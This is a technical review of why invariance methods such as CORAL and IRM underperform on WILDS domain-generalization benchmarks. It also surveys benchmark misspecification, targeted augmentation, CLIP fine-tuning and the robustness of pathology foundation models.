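Even with many domains and unlimited data, an invariance method can make a model ignore useful information. Cameras, for example, differ both in their exact background, which doesn't help identify species at other cameras, and in their habitat, which does. Enforcing invariance across cameras can discard both.

Some photos may be too dark to show whether an animal is a duiker or an impala. If 90% of these animals are duikers at forest cameras and 90% are impalas at grassland cameras, a model that recognises the habitat can be right 90% of the time, including at new cameras. A model whose features contain no information about the camera can't recognise the habitat either, so its accuracy on these photos is 50% if the two habitats are equally common.

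A weaker penalty wouldn't necessarily keep the useful part. In the simple model of Wang and colleagues, a penalty on differences in means removes a feature once the penalty's weight reaches $(a^2/\mu-\mu)/\gamma$, where $a$ measures how well the feature predicts the label, $\mu$ is the weight decay, and $\gamma$ measures how much the feature differs between cameras. Suppose $\mu=0.1$, and $\gamma=1$ for both the habitat and the exact background. If $a$ is 0.3 for the habitat and 0.4 for the background, the thresholds are 0.8 and 1.5. Any weight between them would remove the habitat and keep the background, the opposite of what a developer would want.

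The exact background could well be the better predictor at familiar cameras, since it indicates both the habitat and which animals pass that spot. But many cameras share a habitat, so the habitat may differ less between cameras, which would raise the habitat's threshold. Which effect is stronger depends on the data. Wang and colleagues also note that, with finitely many training domains, researchers can't uniquely identify which features are sensitive to the domain unless they add assumptions about the causes.

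IRM has an advantage here in principle, because it allows features to differ between cameras if they have the same relation to the label. But a forest suggests different species in Guatemala and in central Africa, so habitat alone would not meet this condition. The network would have to combine habitat with the part of the world, and the penalty doesn't directly guide it in doing so.

RxRx1 is an especially clear example of domain differences overlapping with the signal a model needs. The task is to recognise the effect of a genetic treatment on cells while ignoring differences between experimental batches. Koh and colleagues explain that batch differences often act through the same biology as the treatments. For example, cells can multiply more because the growth medium is more concentrated or because a treatment increases the activity of growth genes. Removing every trace of the medium's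 effect could therefore also remove evidence of the treatment's effect.

The batches also differ in cell type. Of the 33 training batches, 16 contain one type, 7 a second, 7 a third and 3 a fourth. If CORAL compares batches at random, 69% of its comparisons are between batches with different cell types. Most of the penalty could then come from differences that a model needs to interpret the image correctly. Comparing only batches with the same cell type would be a simple way to test this.

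The same concern applies to PovertyMap, where countries differ in climate and crops as well as buildings, and to Amazon, where users differ in what they buy as well as how they write. It applies least to Camelyon17, where hospitals differ mainly in staining. Model-based domain generalization succeeded there, which fits this view, though the method differs from CORAL in several other ways.

### Which explanations have experimental support?

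The most direct experimental evidence concerns sampling noise in CORAL, because Napoli changed how minibatches were drawn and retuned the settings for each sampler. However, those experiments were done outside WILDS. Matching features completely under label shift provably hurts performance, and the digit experiments are consistent with this. How much this effect explains CORAL's result on iWildCam is still a conjecture.

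Rosenfeld and colleagues checked their condition on the number of domains with artificial data, but applying it to Camelyon17 would require guessing how many unstable features the slides contain. The bias in IRM's penalty is mathematically certain, but its effect on iWildCam is only suspected. Domain labels plausibly mix nuisance and signal in most of the datasets, and experiments that randomise backgrounds but preserve the habitat can test this more directly than the baseline scores do.

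Koh and colleagues' experiments did not isolate any of the four explanations. All four also depend on the assumption that a model that relied less on unstable features would score higher on the test domains, which may not be true of every dataset.

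## Do these datasets test what invariance methods are built for?

A method that removes unstable features can improve a model's accuracy on the test domains only if relying on those features is what lowered it. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks don't meet this condition. The poor scores of CORAL and IRM would then be partly due to the datasets. Their argument builds on a pattern that other researchers described in 2021.

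### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks. They converted each model's ID and OOD accuracy with the *probit* function $\Phi^{-1}$, then plotted one against the other. This function turns a percentage into the value that has that percentage of a standard normal distribution below it, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

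On many datasets, the models lay close to a straight line when their OOD performance was plotted against their in-distribution performance. For 162 models on FMoW, the line accounted for 98.4% of the variation in OOD performance. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

On iWildCam, one line accounted for 88.1% of the variation among models that had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Models trained from scratch followed a different line, which accounted for only 53.6%.

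On Camelyon17, accuracy at the training hospitals had no clear linear relationship with accuracy at the test hospital. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the test hospital. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relationship. Strong data augmentation narrowed the spread considerably but did not eliminate it.

If wildlife classifiers differed mainly in how much they relied on the background, those that relied on it most would do better at familiar cameras and worse at new ones. Models with the same ID accuracy would then have very different OOD accuracies, and the two accuracies would not follow a straight line. On FMoW, the line leaves less than 2% of the variation in OOD accuracy for such differences, so whatever makes a model better on the earlier images also makes it better on the later ones.

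The line doesn't show that the models avoid unstable features, though. If they all relied on the same one to the same extent, they would all lose accuracy in the new domain, and their accuracies could still form a straight line.

Miller and colleagues also describe a simple setting that produces such a line. The label $y$ is $-1$ or $1$, and the features are normally distributed around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the new domain, $\mu$ becomes $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and $\sigma$ becomes $\gamma\sigma$. If there are many features, a linear classifier trained without any information about $\Delta$ will very probably satisfy

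$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy})$$

With $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy would have about 87.5% OOD accuracy, and one with 90% would have about 81.5%. Both lose accuracy because every feature's signal weakens by the same proportion. The random part of the shift has little effect because, with so many features, it is almost at right angles to the classifier's weights.

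No feature here is less reliable than the others, so an invariance method would have nothing useful to remove. The line no longer holds if someone who knows the models chooses $\Delta$ to lower their accuracy. A shift that happened to reverse a feature many models use could have a similar effect.

### When does a shift expose a spurious feature?

An earlier workshop paper by members of the same team, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the condition in words. In the new domain, the link between the misleading feature and the label must be reversed, or its signal must be sufficiently weaker relative to the noise.

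An example shows how much weaker it has to be. Suppose a model can use two independent features of a tissue patch, cell shape and stain colour. The label $y$ is 1 for tumour and $-1$ for normal tissue, and both classes are equally common. Shape has a mean of $y$ and a standard deviation of 1 at every hospital. Colour has the same mean and standard deviation at the training hospitals, but its mean is $cy$ at the new hospital.

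A model that uses only the sign of the shape feature is right with probability $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, at every hospital. A model that adds the two features is right with probability $\Phi\big((1+c)/\sqrt2\big)$ at the new one:

| Colour signal at the new hospital ($c$) | Shape only | Shape and colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as in training) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% |
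| −1 (reversed) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

The two models are equally accurate when $c$ is about 0.41. If colour loses half its signal, the model that uses it drops from 92.1% to 85.6% but still beats the model that ignores it. A large drop in a new domain therefore doesn't show that an invariant model would do better there. This matters for WILDS because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which ordinary training had a large drop.

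The choice of other models in the comparison also matters. With $c=0.5$, a model that gives colour half as much weight as shape is 91.0% accurate at the training hospitals and 86.8% accurate at the new one, where it beats both models in the table. As the weight on colour rises from zero to that of shape, ID accuracy keeps rising while OOD accuracy rises and then falls, so plotting one against the other gives a curve. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports a moon-shaped pattern when a spurious correlation is present. It also finds that using how often pairs of models agree to predict OOD accuracy without labels is less reliable in that case.

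If colour is fully reversed, increasing its weight from zero to that of shape raises ID accuracy from 84.1% to 92.1% and lowers OOD accuracy from 84.1% to 50%. A real collection of models would also include some that are more accurate on both, perhaps because they had more training data. The positive correlation this creates can cancel out the negative one from colour. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore expect no strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on a suitable test, and they call benchmarks that have one *misspecified* for judging whether removing spurious correlations helps.

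Handwritten digits with artificial colours can be designed to meet the condition. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version with three domains, one of which reverses the link between colour and label. The baseline methods did well on the other two domains and poorly on that one. Adding another domain with the usual link left a large gap between the worst result and the rest, but adding one with a reversed link made the gap much smaller. A dataset can therefore meet the condition and still be an unfair test if nothing in the training domains shows that colour is unreliable.

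Even on coloured digits, the advantage of invariance methods can be small. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared ERM and IRM over five runs, along with a model that had only grey images and so couldn't use colour:

| Training examples | ERM | IRM | Grey images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

With 500 examples, ignoring colour gained 13 points, but IRM gained only 3. Its leads over ERM are 2.0 and 1.5 standard errors, so either could be due to chance. The same paper argues that methods that compare groups or feature statistics should do best when the misleading signal is simple and changes strongly between domains. The shifts in DomainBed are subtler and involve many features at once, so they could suit these methods less well. A more suitable dataset might therefore help IRM, but perhaps not enough to make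 it a good method.

### Which WILDS datasets meet the condition?

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) examines datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. It classifies many of the image datasets as misspecified because they show accuracy on the line, and it identifies spurious correlations as a concern in CivilComments. It recommends prioritizing benchmarks without accuracy on the line and warns that averaging results over several datasets can hide important differences.

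The 2021 correlations suggest how three of the main datasets fare on this criterion. FMoW clearly fails as a test of removing spurious correlations, because its line is almost exact. iWildCam fails for pretrained models, but the evidence that it fails is weaker for models trained from scratch. Camelyon17 passes because it has no clear line.

That verdict makes it harder to blame the datasets for the methods' results. Among the five main datasets, CORAL lost most clearly to ERM on Camelyon17. But model-based domain generalization had its greatest success there, so at least on this dataset, ignoring the right things could improve accuracy.

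However, the absence of a line doesn't prove that spurious features are responsible. Accuracy on Camelyon17 varies widely even between training runs with identical settings, and the small number of slides may contribute. Miller and colleagues examined this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos. When they made test sets out of many altered copies of a few images, the models' OOD accuracies became more scattered. Doing the same to the training images had much less effect. Many patches from the test hospital in Camelyon17 are also similar, because they come from so few slides.

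The same dataset could also pass or fail the audit depending on how researchers train the models. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that higher ID accuracy can go with lower OOD accuracy when models fit noisy training labels exactly. On coloured digits, the positive relationship returned when training stopped before the models had fitted the noise. The paper also shows the negative relationship on FMoW images.

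A line can also be misleading. In the earlier example, let $c=0$, so that colour is useless at the new hospital. Suppose all the models add shape and colour, but some also add random noise to the result. A model with a noise variance of 2 would be 84.1% accurate at the training hospitals and 69.1% at the new one. For all these models, the probit of OOD accuracy is half the probit of ID accuracy, so they form a perfect line. Yet a model that uses only shape would be 84.1% accurate in both places. Someone who audited the dataset without including that model would wrongly conclude that ignoring colour can't improve accuracy at the new hospital.

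*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* provides evidence that this can happen in practice. It found trade-offs between ID and OOD accuracy among classifiers deliberately trained to use different features, and a collection of networks trained in the usual way might contain no such classifiers. Earlier theoretical work by Mania and Sra points to the same weakness, because it derives the straight line from an assumption that models are similar. Roughly, the assumption is that a less accurate model is rarely right about an example that a more accurate one gets wrong.

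Researchers who keep only the models with the highest ID accuracy may also miss the trade-off. A straight line is therefore reasonable evidence about the plotted models, but weaker evidence about what a different training method could achieve.

### Subsets hidden by the average

A test set can also have a strong positive correlation overall while containing many examples with the opposite pattern. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the OODSelect method to find such examples.

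The researchers first train hundreds or thousands of models on the same domains and record which test examples each one classifies correctly. OODSelect then searches for a subset of a chosen size on which the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset is as low as possible. It uses 60% of the models for this search and another 20% to choose its settings, and the reported correlations come from the remaining 20%.

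For each WILDS test set, the table gives the largest tested subset that still had a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme accuracies affect it less.

| Test set | Correlation on all examples | Examples in the subset | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, hospital with 129,838 patches | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
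| Camelyon17, hospital with 146,722 patches | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |

The result for CivilComments is strong by either measure. The result for the larger hospital is weaker because its rank correlation is positive, which suggests that a few unusual models produced the negative figure. Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations leaves their conclusions unchanged, but for this hospital it changes the sign. The largest subset with a rank correlation of −0.3 or lower has 15,000 patches, about 10% of the total.

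Neither hospital matches the size of the official validation hospital (34,904 patches) or test hospital (85,054), so the researchers appear to have held out two of the hospitals that WILDS uses for training. This may help explain why they found strong correlations on Camelyon17 when Miller and colleagues had found no clear line. It also means their results don't directly concern the hospital where CORAL and IRM did so badly.

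The study left out iWildCam but included DomainBed's camera-trap photos, where the correlation was 0.89 over all 6,122 test photos and −0.40 over a subset of 1,500. The subset includes bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded photos include bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. One would expect a difference like this if the models had learned to depend on good lighting.

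### How much does the selection build in?

OODSelect searches for a negative correlation, so finding one among the models used for the search would mean little. Testing the subset on other models guards against this, as does comparing it with other subsets of the same size. On all three WILDS test sets, the correlation stayed positive for randomly chosen examples and for the ones that models misclassified most often. The search also doesn't always find a large subset. On PACS, a DomainBed dataset that mixes photos and drawings, the largest subset that reached a correlation of −0.3 had only 250 of 3,929 images.

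But the researchers tested the subsets only on new models, using the same images. Models that learn from the same data tend to make similar mistakes, so a subset chosen to make some of them fail will often make the others fail too. They partly addressed this on a set of chest X-rays by using different types of network for the search and the test. The correlation changed in strength but remained negative. A stricter check would be to identify what the selected images have in common, use that description to pick images from another hospital, and see whether the pattern recurs.

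A negative correlation can also arise without a spurious feature. A model can raise its average accuracy on CivilComments by calling fewer comments toxic, even though it then misses more toxic ones. A subset with many toxic comments could therefore have a negative correlation even if every model used the same features. On the chest X-rays, the share of healthy images was almost the same in the subset (39%) as in the full set (38%), so this explanation is unlikely there. The same comparison would be especially informative for CivilComments.

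The X-ray subset differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race and in how many had certain conditions, and models that were better overall did worse on patients with some conditions of the lining of the lungs. Tissue slides have no comparable metadata, so it is unknown what distinguishes the selected Camelyon17 patches. The correlations also don't show how much accuracy changes. A correlation of −0.96 means that accuracy on the subset falls very consistently as ID accuracy rises, but the fall could be 1 point or 30.

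OODSelect therefore weakens the case that a straight line means a dataset has no spurious features. It doesn't show that an invariance method would do better on these subsets, because it compared models without testing whether CORAL or IRM corrected the problem.

### The case for hospitals and cameras as tests

A practical reply is that Koh and colleagues set out to reproduce situations in which models are used. A laboratory that buys a tumour detector wants it to work on its own slides, and an ecologist wants correct species labels from a newly installed camera. A method that does worse than ERM in these situations fails in use, whether or not the shift meets a theoretical condition. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related view, that a correlation isn't spurious if it still holds on average in new domains. In the tissue example, if colour kept half its signal at the new hospital,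 a developer who discarded it would lose 1.5 points of accuracy there for no benefit.

The reply is convincing when the goal is average accuracy in new places, but less so when the errors fall on particular people. Stanford HAI gives the example of a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis to treat it, and the model used the tube as a cue. Such a model could score well at a new hospital that also treats its patients with tubes, but it would do worst on patients not yet diagnosed, who need it most.

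But this example is also a problem for invariance across hospitals. If tubes accompany collapsed lungs equally often at every hospital, the cue is invariant, and comparing hospitals gives no basis for removing it. Exposing the error requires testing on patients without tubes, and correcting it requires information about which patients have them, but the hospital's name doesn't identify either group.

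## What has raised accuracy on unseen domains?

Two approaches have clearly beaten ordinary training at new hospitals and camera traps. One alters the training images to imitate how domains differ, and the other starts from a large model already trained on many other images. The first requires knowing what varies between domains and which of those differences matter, which can't be learned from a hospital's name or a camera's number.

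### Targeted augmentation

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, sort the features of an input by whether they vary between domains and whether they help to predict the label in new domains:

| | Helps to predict the label | Doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Varies between domains | habitat; tissue features linked to cancer stage | exact background; stain colour |
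| Doesn't vary between domains | the animal itself | the direction the animal faces |

Generic augmentations, such as flipping a photo, change features like the direction the animal faces. Domain-invariant augmentations try to randomise everything that varies between domains, including the habitat. A *targeted augmentation* randomises the specific background but keeps the habitat the same.

Gao and colleagues compared these options mathematically for linear regression. In their model, each domain has its own average for every feature that varies between domains. These averages have variance $\tau^2$ across domains, and individual examples vary around them with variance $\sigma^2$. The label depends on the domain's averages for the useful features but not the spurious ones. The test domains come from the same distribution as the training domains.

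The analysis assumes unlimited examples from each domain, so any remaining error comes from having too few domains. For example, if the only savanna camera in the training set happens to face a fallen log, a model can use the log as a sign of savanna, however many photos that camera takes.

Let $D$ be the number of training domains and $p$ the number of features that vary between them. Let $\gamma^2=\tau^2/\sigma^2$, and let $\beta$ be the weights that link the useful domain averages to the label. The results compare each model's expected squared error in new domains with that of the best possible linear model, using the quantity

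$$K=\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\lVert\beta\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

| Training | Excess error in new domains |
|---|---|
| No augmentation, or generic augmentation | at least $K(1-D/p)$ when $D<p$ |
| Domain-invariant augmentation | exactly $K$, however many domains there are |
| Targeted augmentation | shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log D/D$ once $D$ is large enough |

$K$ is the error added by ignoring the habitat and every other useful feature that varies between domains. With 200 training domains, 5 useful features, 500 spurious ones and $\gamma^2=10$, the formulas give an excess error of at least $0.60K$ without augmentation and at most about $0.06K$ with targeted augmentation. Targeted augmentation randomises the spurious features, so the model only has to learn about 5 domain-dependent features, for which 200 domains are enough.

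In simulations with 100,000 examples, the methods behaved as the theory predicts. With only 5,000 examples, generic augmentation also helped, and domain-invariant augmentation beat no augmentation when there were few domains. The theory's ranking of the methods therefore depends on having plenty of data.

### Animals on new backgrounds, and varied stains

For iWildCam, the targeted augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it onto an empty photo from the training set, using existing masks that mark which pixels belong to the animal. The new background must come from a camera that has photographed the same species. The augmentation can therefore move an elephant from one savanna to another, but not to a forest in Guatemala. A species recorded by only one training camera gets no background from another place, so the augmentation may help less with the rarest species.

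This procedure combines the camera and species labels to find which animals each camera has recorded, as a rough guide to habitat. It does not use the camera labels to penalise differences between cameras. To check the guide, Gao and colleagues used approximate coordinates, available for about half of the locations, to paste animals only within the same country. Macro F1 at new cameras was 36.7, almost the same as the 36.5 from matching species.

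For Camelyon17, the augmentation varies the stain colour. A fixed matrix $M$ describes how haematoxylin, eosin and a third stain absorb light. The procedure converts a patch's pixel values $x$ into stain amounts $S$, changes them at random and converts them back:

$$S=-\log(x)\,M^{-1}\qquad x'=\exp\!\big(-(\alpha S+b)M\big)$$

The factor $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the shift $b$ is close to 0. The cells keep their shapes, and the procedure doesn't require a label for the hospital each patch came from.

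Models are prone to use colour as a shortcut in this dataset because tumour and normal patches differ in average colour at the training hospitals. But the hospitals' patients also differ in cancer stage, which affects how tumours look. Most patients at two of the training hospitals had an earlier stage, while nearly half of those at the third had a later one. Penalising all differences between hospitals could therefore suppress useful information about tumours along with the colour of the dye.

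The table gives macro F1 for iWildCam over five training runs and average accuracy for Camelyon17 over 20, with standard errors in brackets. RandAugment, which applies random generic distortions, was the best of the other methods on both datasets.

| Training | iWildCam, familiar cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | Camelyon17, training hospitals | Camelyon17, fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.5 | 30.2 (0.3) | 89.3% | 65.2% (2.6) |
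| RandAugment | 48.9 | 33.3 (0.2) | 94.9% | 75.3% (1.7) |
| LISA | 45.4 | 29.6 (0.4) | 91.0% | 73.6% (1.4) |
| CORAL | 42.4 | 30.3 (0.6) | 92.3% | 62.3% (3.0) |
| DANN | 41.2 | 28.6 (0.2) | 86.1% | 64.5% (1.9) |
| IRM | 39.4 | 27.8 (0.1) | 88.0% | 62.4% (3.1) |
| Targeted augmentation | 50.2 | 36.5 (0.4) | 96.7% | 90.5% (0.9) |

(DANN's iWildCam result is for a variant that also takes the predicted class into account.)

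Targeted augmentation beat RandAugment by 3.2 points on iWildCam and 15.2 on Camelyon17, and both leads are at least seven standard errors. On iWildCam, IRM scored much higher than the 15.1 that Koh and colleagues had reported, but still lower than ordinary training. Poor settings may therefore have caused part of IRM's earlier failure.

Targeted augmentation narrowed the gap in scores between familiar and new cameras from 16.3 points to 13.7. It improved both scores, but raised the score for new cameras more. CORAL's gap was smaller, at 12.1 points, but only because it did worse at familiar cameras.

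### How much does keeping the habitat matter?

To test whether the habitat matters, Gao and colleagues also pasted animals onto backgrounds from all the training cameras. Macro F1 at new cameras fell from 36.5 to 34.7, a difference of 2.8 standard errors. The effect was larger in a similar test on birdsong recordings, where macro F1 on new microphones was 37.8 when each call was pasted only onto recordings from the same region and 33.7 when regions were mixed.

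These results support the argument that invariance methods can discard useful signal along with nuisance variation, but on iWildCam this seems to explain the smaller part of the gain. Pasting animals onto any background breaks the link between an animal and its exact background. This alone raised the score from 30.2 to 34.7, which is 4.5 of the total 6.3-point gain and already better than RandAugment. Keeping the habitat added the other 1.8 points.

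In the theory with unlimited data, a model that ignores everything that varies between domains has a high error. Pasting animals onto any background worked better than would be expected from this result, perhaps because real datasets are closer to the simulation with limited data. The augmentation also leaves some photos unchanged, so the comparison doesn't remove all information about habitat. There was no equivalent test on Camelyon17, so we don't know how much of the gain there depends on keeping the features linked to cancer stage.

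### Mixing frequencies and pixels

Designing a targeted augmentation requires knowledge of animals or dyes, and cutting animals out of images also requires masks. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Frequency-Pixel Connect, a method meant to avoid both requirements.

The method uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. The amplitude of each wave is its strength, and the phase is its position. Phases preserve much of an image's structure, while amplitudes carry more of its overall style. The method takes two images from different domains and mixes part of their amplitudes, using a random ratio $r$:

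$$A_{\text{mix}}=(1-r)A_1+rA_2$$

It then combines the mixed amplitudes with the first image's phases and converts the result back into an image. The outlines come from the first image, but some of the style comes from the second. Finally, the method blends in a pixel-by-pixel average of the two images, which restores some detail.

Before training on these images, the network learns from unlabelled images that include some from the target domains, so the method is solving an easier problem than domain generalization. The ablation shows how much each step contributed:

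| Augmentation after pretraining | iWildCam, new cameras | Camelyon17, fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 91.4% |
| Pixel mixing only | 29.1 | 69.8% |
| Frequency mixing only | 34.2 | 95.3% |
| Both | 36.3 | 96.3% |

On Camelyon17, pretraining and careful fine-tuning had already brought accuracy to 91.4%, so the new augmentation accounts for only the last 4.9 points. On iWildCam, almost all of the improvement came from the augmentation, but the final score is about the same as copy-and-paste achieved without unlabelled photos. Mixing two domains can also do serious harm, since pixel mixing alone lowered accuracy on Camelyon17 by more than 21 points. The mixing ratios also need tuning, which again raises the problem of choosing settings without labels from the target domain.

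Wang and colleagues explain the gain using *connectivity*, which measures how hard it is for a classifier to tell two groups of images apart. According to earlier work, accuracy in a new domain should be higher when groups that differ only in domain, or only in class, have higher connectivity than groups that differ in both. On Camelyon17, Frequency-Pixel Connect raised the ratio of connectivity between groups that differ only in domain to connectivity between groups that differ in both from 7.5 to 40. But varying the stain colour, one of the most successful augmentations on this dataset, lowered both this ratio and the equivalent ratio for class, so connectivity can't be the full explanation.

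A language model can also supply some of the knowledge about why domains differ. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, built an agent that asks a developer how a medical model will be used, tests the model on simulated changes and recommends augmentations. Retraining with those augmentations recovered up to 15% of the accuracy lost at a held-out Camelyon17 hospital, more than a standard automatic choice of augmentations did.

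### Fine-tuning image–text models

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on images from the web and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training moves the lists for matching images and captions closer together and the lists for mismatched ones further apart. CLIP can then classify a photo without further training by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of an impala". This is called *zero-shot* classification.

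Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, compared ways of adapting CLIP to labelled data. Standard fine-tuning replaces the captions with a new classifier and trains it together with the image network. The proposed method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption and continues with CLIP's original training objective. The table gives results for a medium-sized version of CLIP. For new cameras and the worst region, the brackets show 95% confidence intervals over five runs:

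| Method | iWildCam, familiar cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW, earlier years | FMoW, worst region in later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4% | 18.7% |
| New classifier only | 44.5 | 31.1 (0.4) | 48.2% | 30.5% (0.3) |
| Standard fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.0 (0.5) | 68.5% | 39.2% (0.7) |
| FLYP | 52.2 | 35.6 (1.2) | 68.6% | 41.3% (0.8) |

Standard fine-tuning of CLIP scored 4 points higher than the original WILDS baseline on photos from new cameras and 7 points higher in FMoW's worst region. The training used no domain labels. Goyal and colleagues chose their settings using data from the training domains, so they didn't need labelled photos from other cameras.

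FLYP's advantage over standard fine-tuning is different on the two datasets. On iWildCam, it gained 4.1 points at familiar cameras but only 0.6 at new ones, which is within the uncertainty, so the gap widened from 13.1 points to 16.6. On FMoW, it gained 2.1 points in the worst region and almost nothing on the earlier images. (The two FMoW columns don't give a gap, because only the last is for the worst region.)

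*Weight ensembling*, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, raised FLYP's score at new cameras from 35.6 to 37.1 and left its score at familiar cameras almost unchanged. It may help because fine-tuning discards some of what the original model had learned and averaging restores part of it.

Larger models have improved the iWildCam scores much more. The first four rows below come from the WILDS leaderboard as Goyal and colleagues reported it, and the last two from Gao and colleagues' experiments with CLIP:

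| Model | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, best leaderboard entry | 47.5 | 33.0 | 14.5 |
| PNASNet, ordinary training | 52.8 | 38.5 | 14.3 |
| ViT-L, ordinary training | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 |
| Model Soups (average of over 70 models) | 57.6 | 43.3 | 14.3 |
| Large CLIP, FLYP with weight ensembling | 59.9 | 46.0 | 13.9 |
| Large CLIP, standard fine-tuning | 55.6 | 43.5 | 12.1 |
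| Large CLIP, animals on new backgrounds | 56.6 | 45.5 | 11.1 |

From the first row to the fifth, the score at new cameras rose by 13 points, far more than any invariance method has achieved on this dataset. Larger pretrained models recognise animals better everywhere, but the gap between familiar and new cameras barely changed and is still about 14 points. As a share of the score at familiar cameras, the gap fell from 31% to 23%.

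Targeted augmentation helps a large CLIP model less than it helps the smaller network, adding 2.0 points at new cameras compared with 6.3. On Camelyon17, it raised CLIP's accuracy at the fifth hospital from 96.0% to 97.1%, so CLIP had already closed most of the gap there without any special treatment of colour.

### Newer results on cameras and satellite images

Scores on iWildCam and FMoW rose further after FLYP. *AutoFT* (2024) searches for the fine-tuning objective that works best on a small set of at most 1,000 OOD validation examples. Metadata determines which cameras or years supply these examples, so it affects which objective is chosen. AutoFT scored 6.0 points higher than FLYP at new iWildCam cameras and beat the previous best result for FMoW's worst region by 1.5 points.

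More recent methods are designed to preserve what CLIP learned in pretraining. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), Morelli, Uselis and colleagues used a second network to break CLIP's image representation into separate features, such as "ladder" or "red paint". After standard fine-tuning, only 19% of the original features remained in use. Their method penalises the model for activating features that the original CLIP hadn't used for an image, so fine-tuning mainly changes the weight of existing features.

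Preserving CLIP's knowledge worked well on ImageNet and related test sets. But on iWildCam and FMoW, fine-tuning gave a large gain over zero-shot classification, and the newer methods mostly raised ID accuracy. Preservation may help less on these datasets because CLIP has little relevant knowledge to preserve. Its zero-shot macro F1 at new cameras was only 11.0. *Accuracy on the Line* similarly suggests that CLIP models stay close to the usual ID–OOD line on FMoW because web images probably include few satellite images.

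*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports consistent OOD gains on both datasets with four versions of CLIP. But it describes an FMoW training set of more than 340,000 images and a test set from held-out countries. The official WILDS version has 76,863 training images, and its training and test sets cover the same regions. If the paper's description is accurate, its FMoW scores aren't comparable with those above.

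Another approach is to give a model more information about the domain, which is the opposite of enforcing invariance. *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (2023) uses the camera's identity on iWildCam, and the region on FMoW, to infer a context for each image. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) adapts to each new domain using a few of its images. With a medium-sized CLIP model, this method beat the previous one of its kind by 5.1 points of macro F1 on iWildCam and 3.1 points in FMoW's worst region. With a larger model, the gains shrank to 2.1 and 0.3 points.

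### Could the pretraining data include the test images?

The camera-trap photos in iWildCam are public, and OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data, so outsiders can't rule out that it includes some of the test photos. If it does, the cameras that took them are not new to CLIP. There seems to be no published check of this for WILDS. Researchers could start by searching for the test photos in LAION, a public collection of web images used to train one version of CLIP.

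The available scores give only indirect evidence about whether the test photos were in the pretraining data. CLIP's poor zero-shot results make it unlikely that it memorised many of them together with their species names, but it could still have learned the test cameras' backgrounds from photos without useful captions. The steady leaderboard gap between familiar and new cameras is weak evidence against contamination by photos from the new cameras alone, since that should have narrowed the gap. If the pretraining data included photos from both groups of cameras, both scores could rise and leave the gap unchanged.

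### Pathology models at new hospitals

In pathology, developers have trained large *foundation models* on millions of tissue images from many hospitals. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten such models and found that, despite this variety, all of them strongly encoded the hospital an image came from. The hospital was generally easier to predict from a model's features than the type of cancer.

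The paper also introduced a *robustness index*, which is based on the images whose features are most similar to those of a given image. The index is high if these neighbours tend to show the same kind of tissue and low if they tend to come from the same hospital. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, which means that biology had more influence than the hospital. When classifiers built on the features made mistakes, they tended to confuse an image with images of another class from the same hospital.

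A larger study reached similar conclusions. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, and the company Aignostics developed PathoROB, a benchmark with about 100,000 tissue patches from 34 medical centres. In results published in June 2026, the hospital a patch came from could be predicted from the features of 20 foundation models with 88–98% accuracy. One model classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

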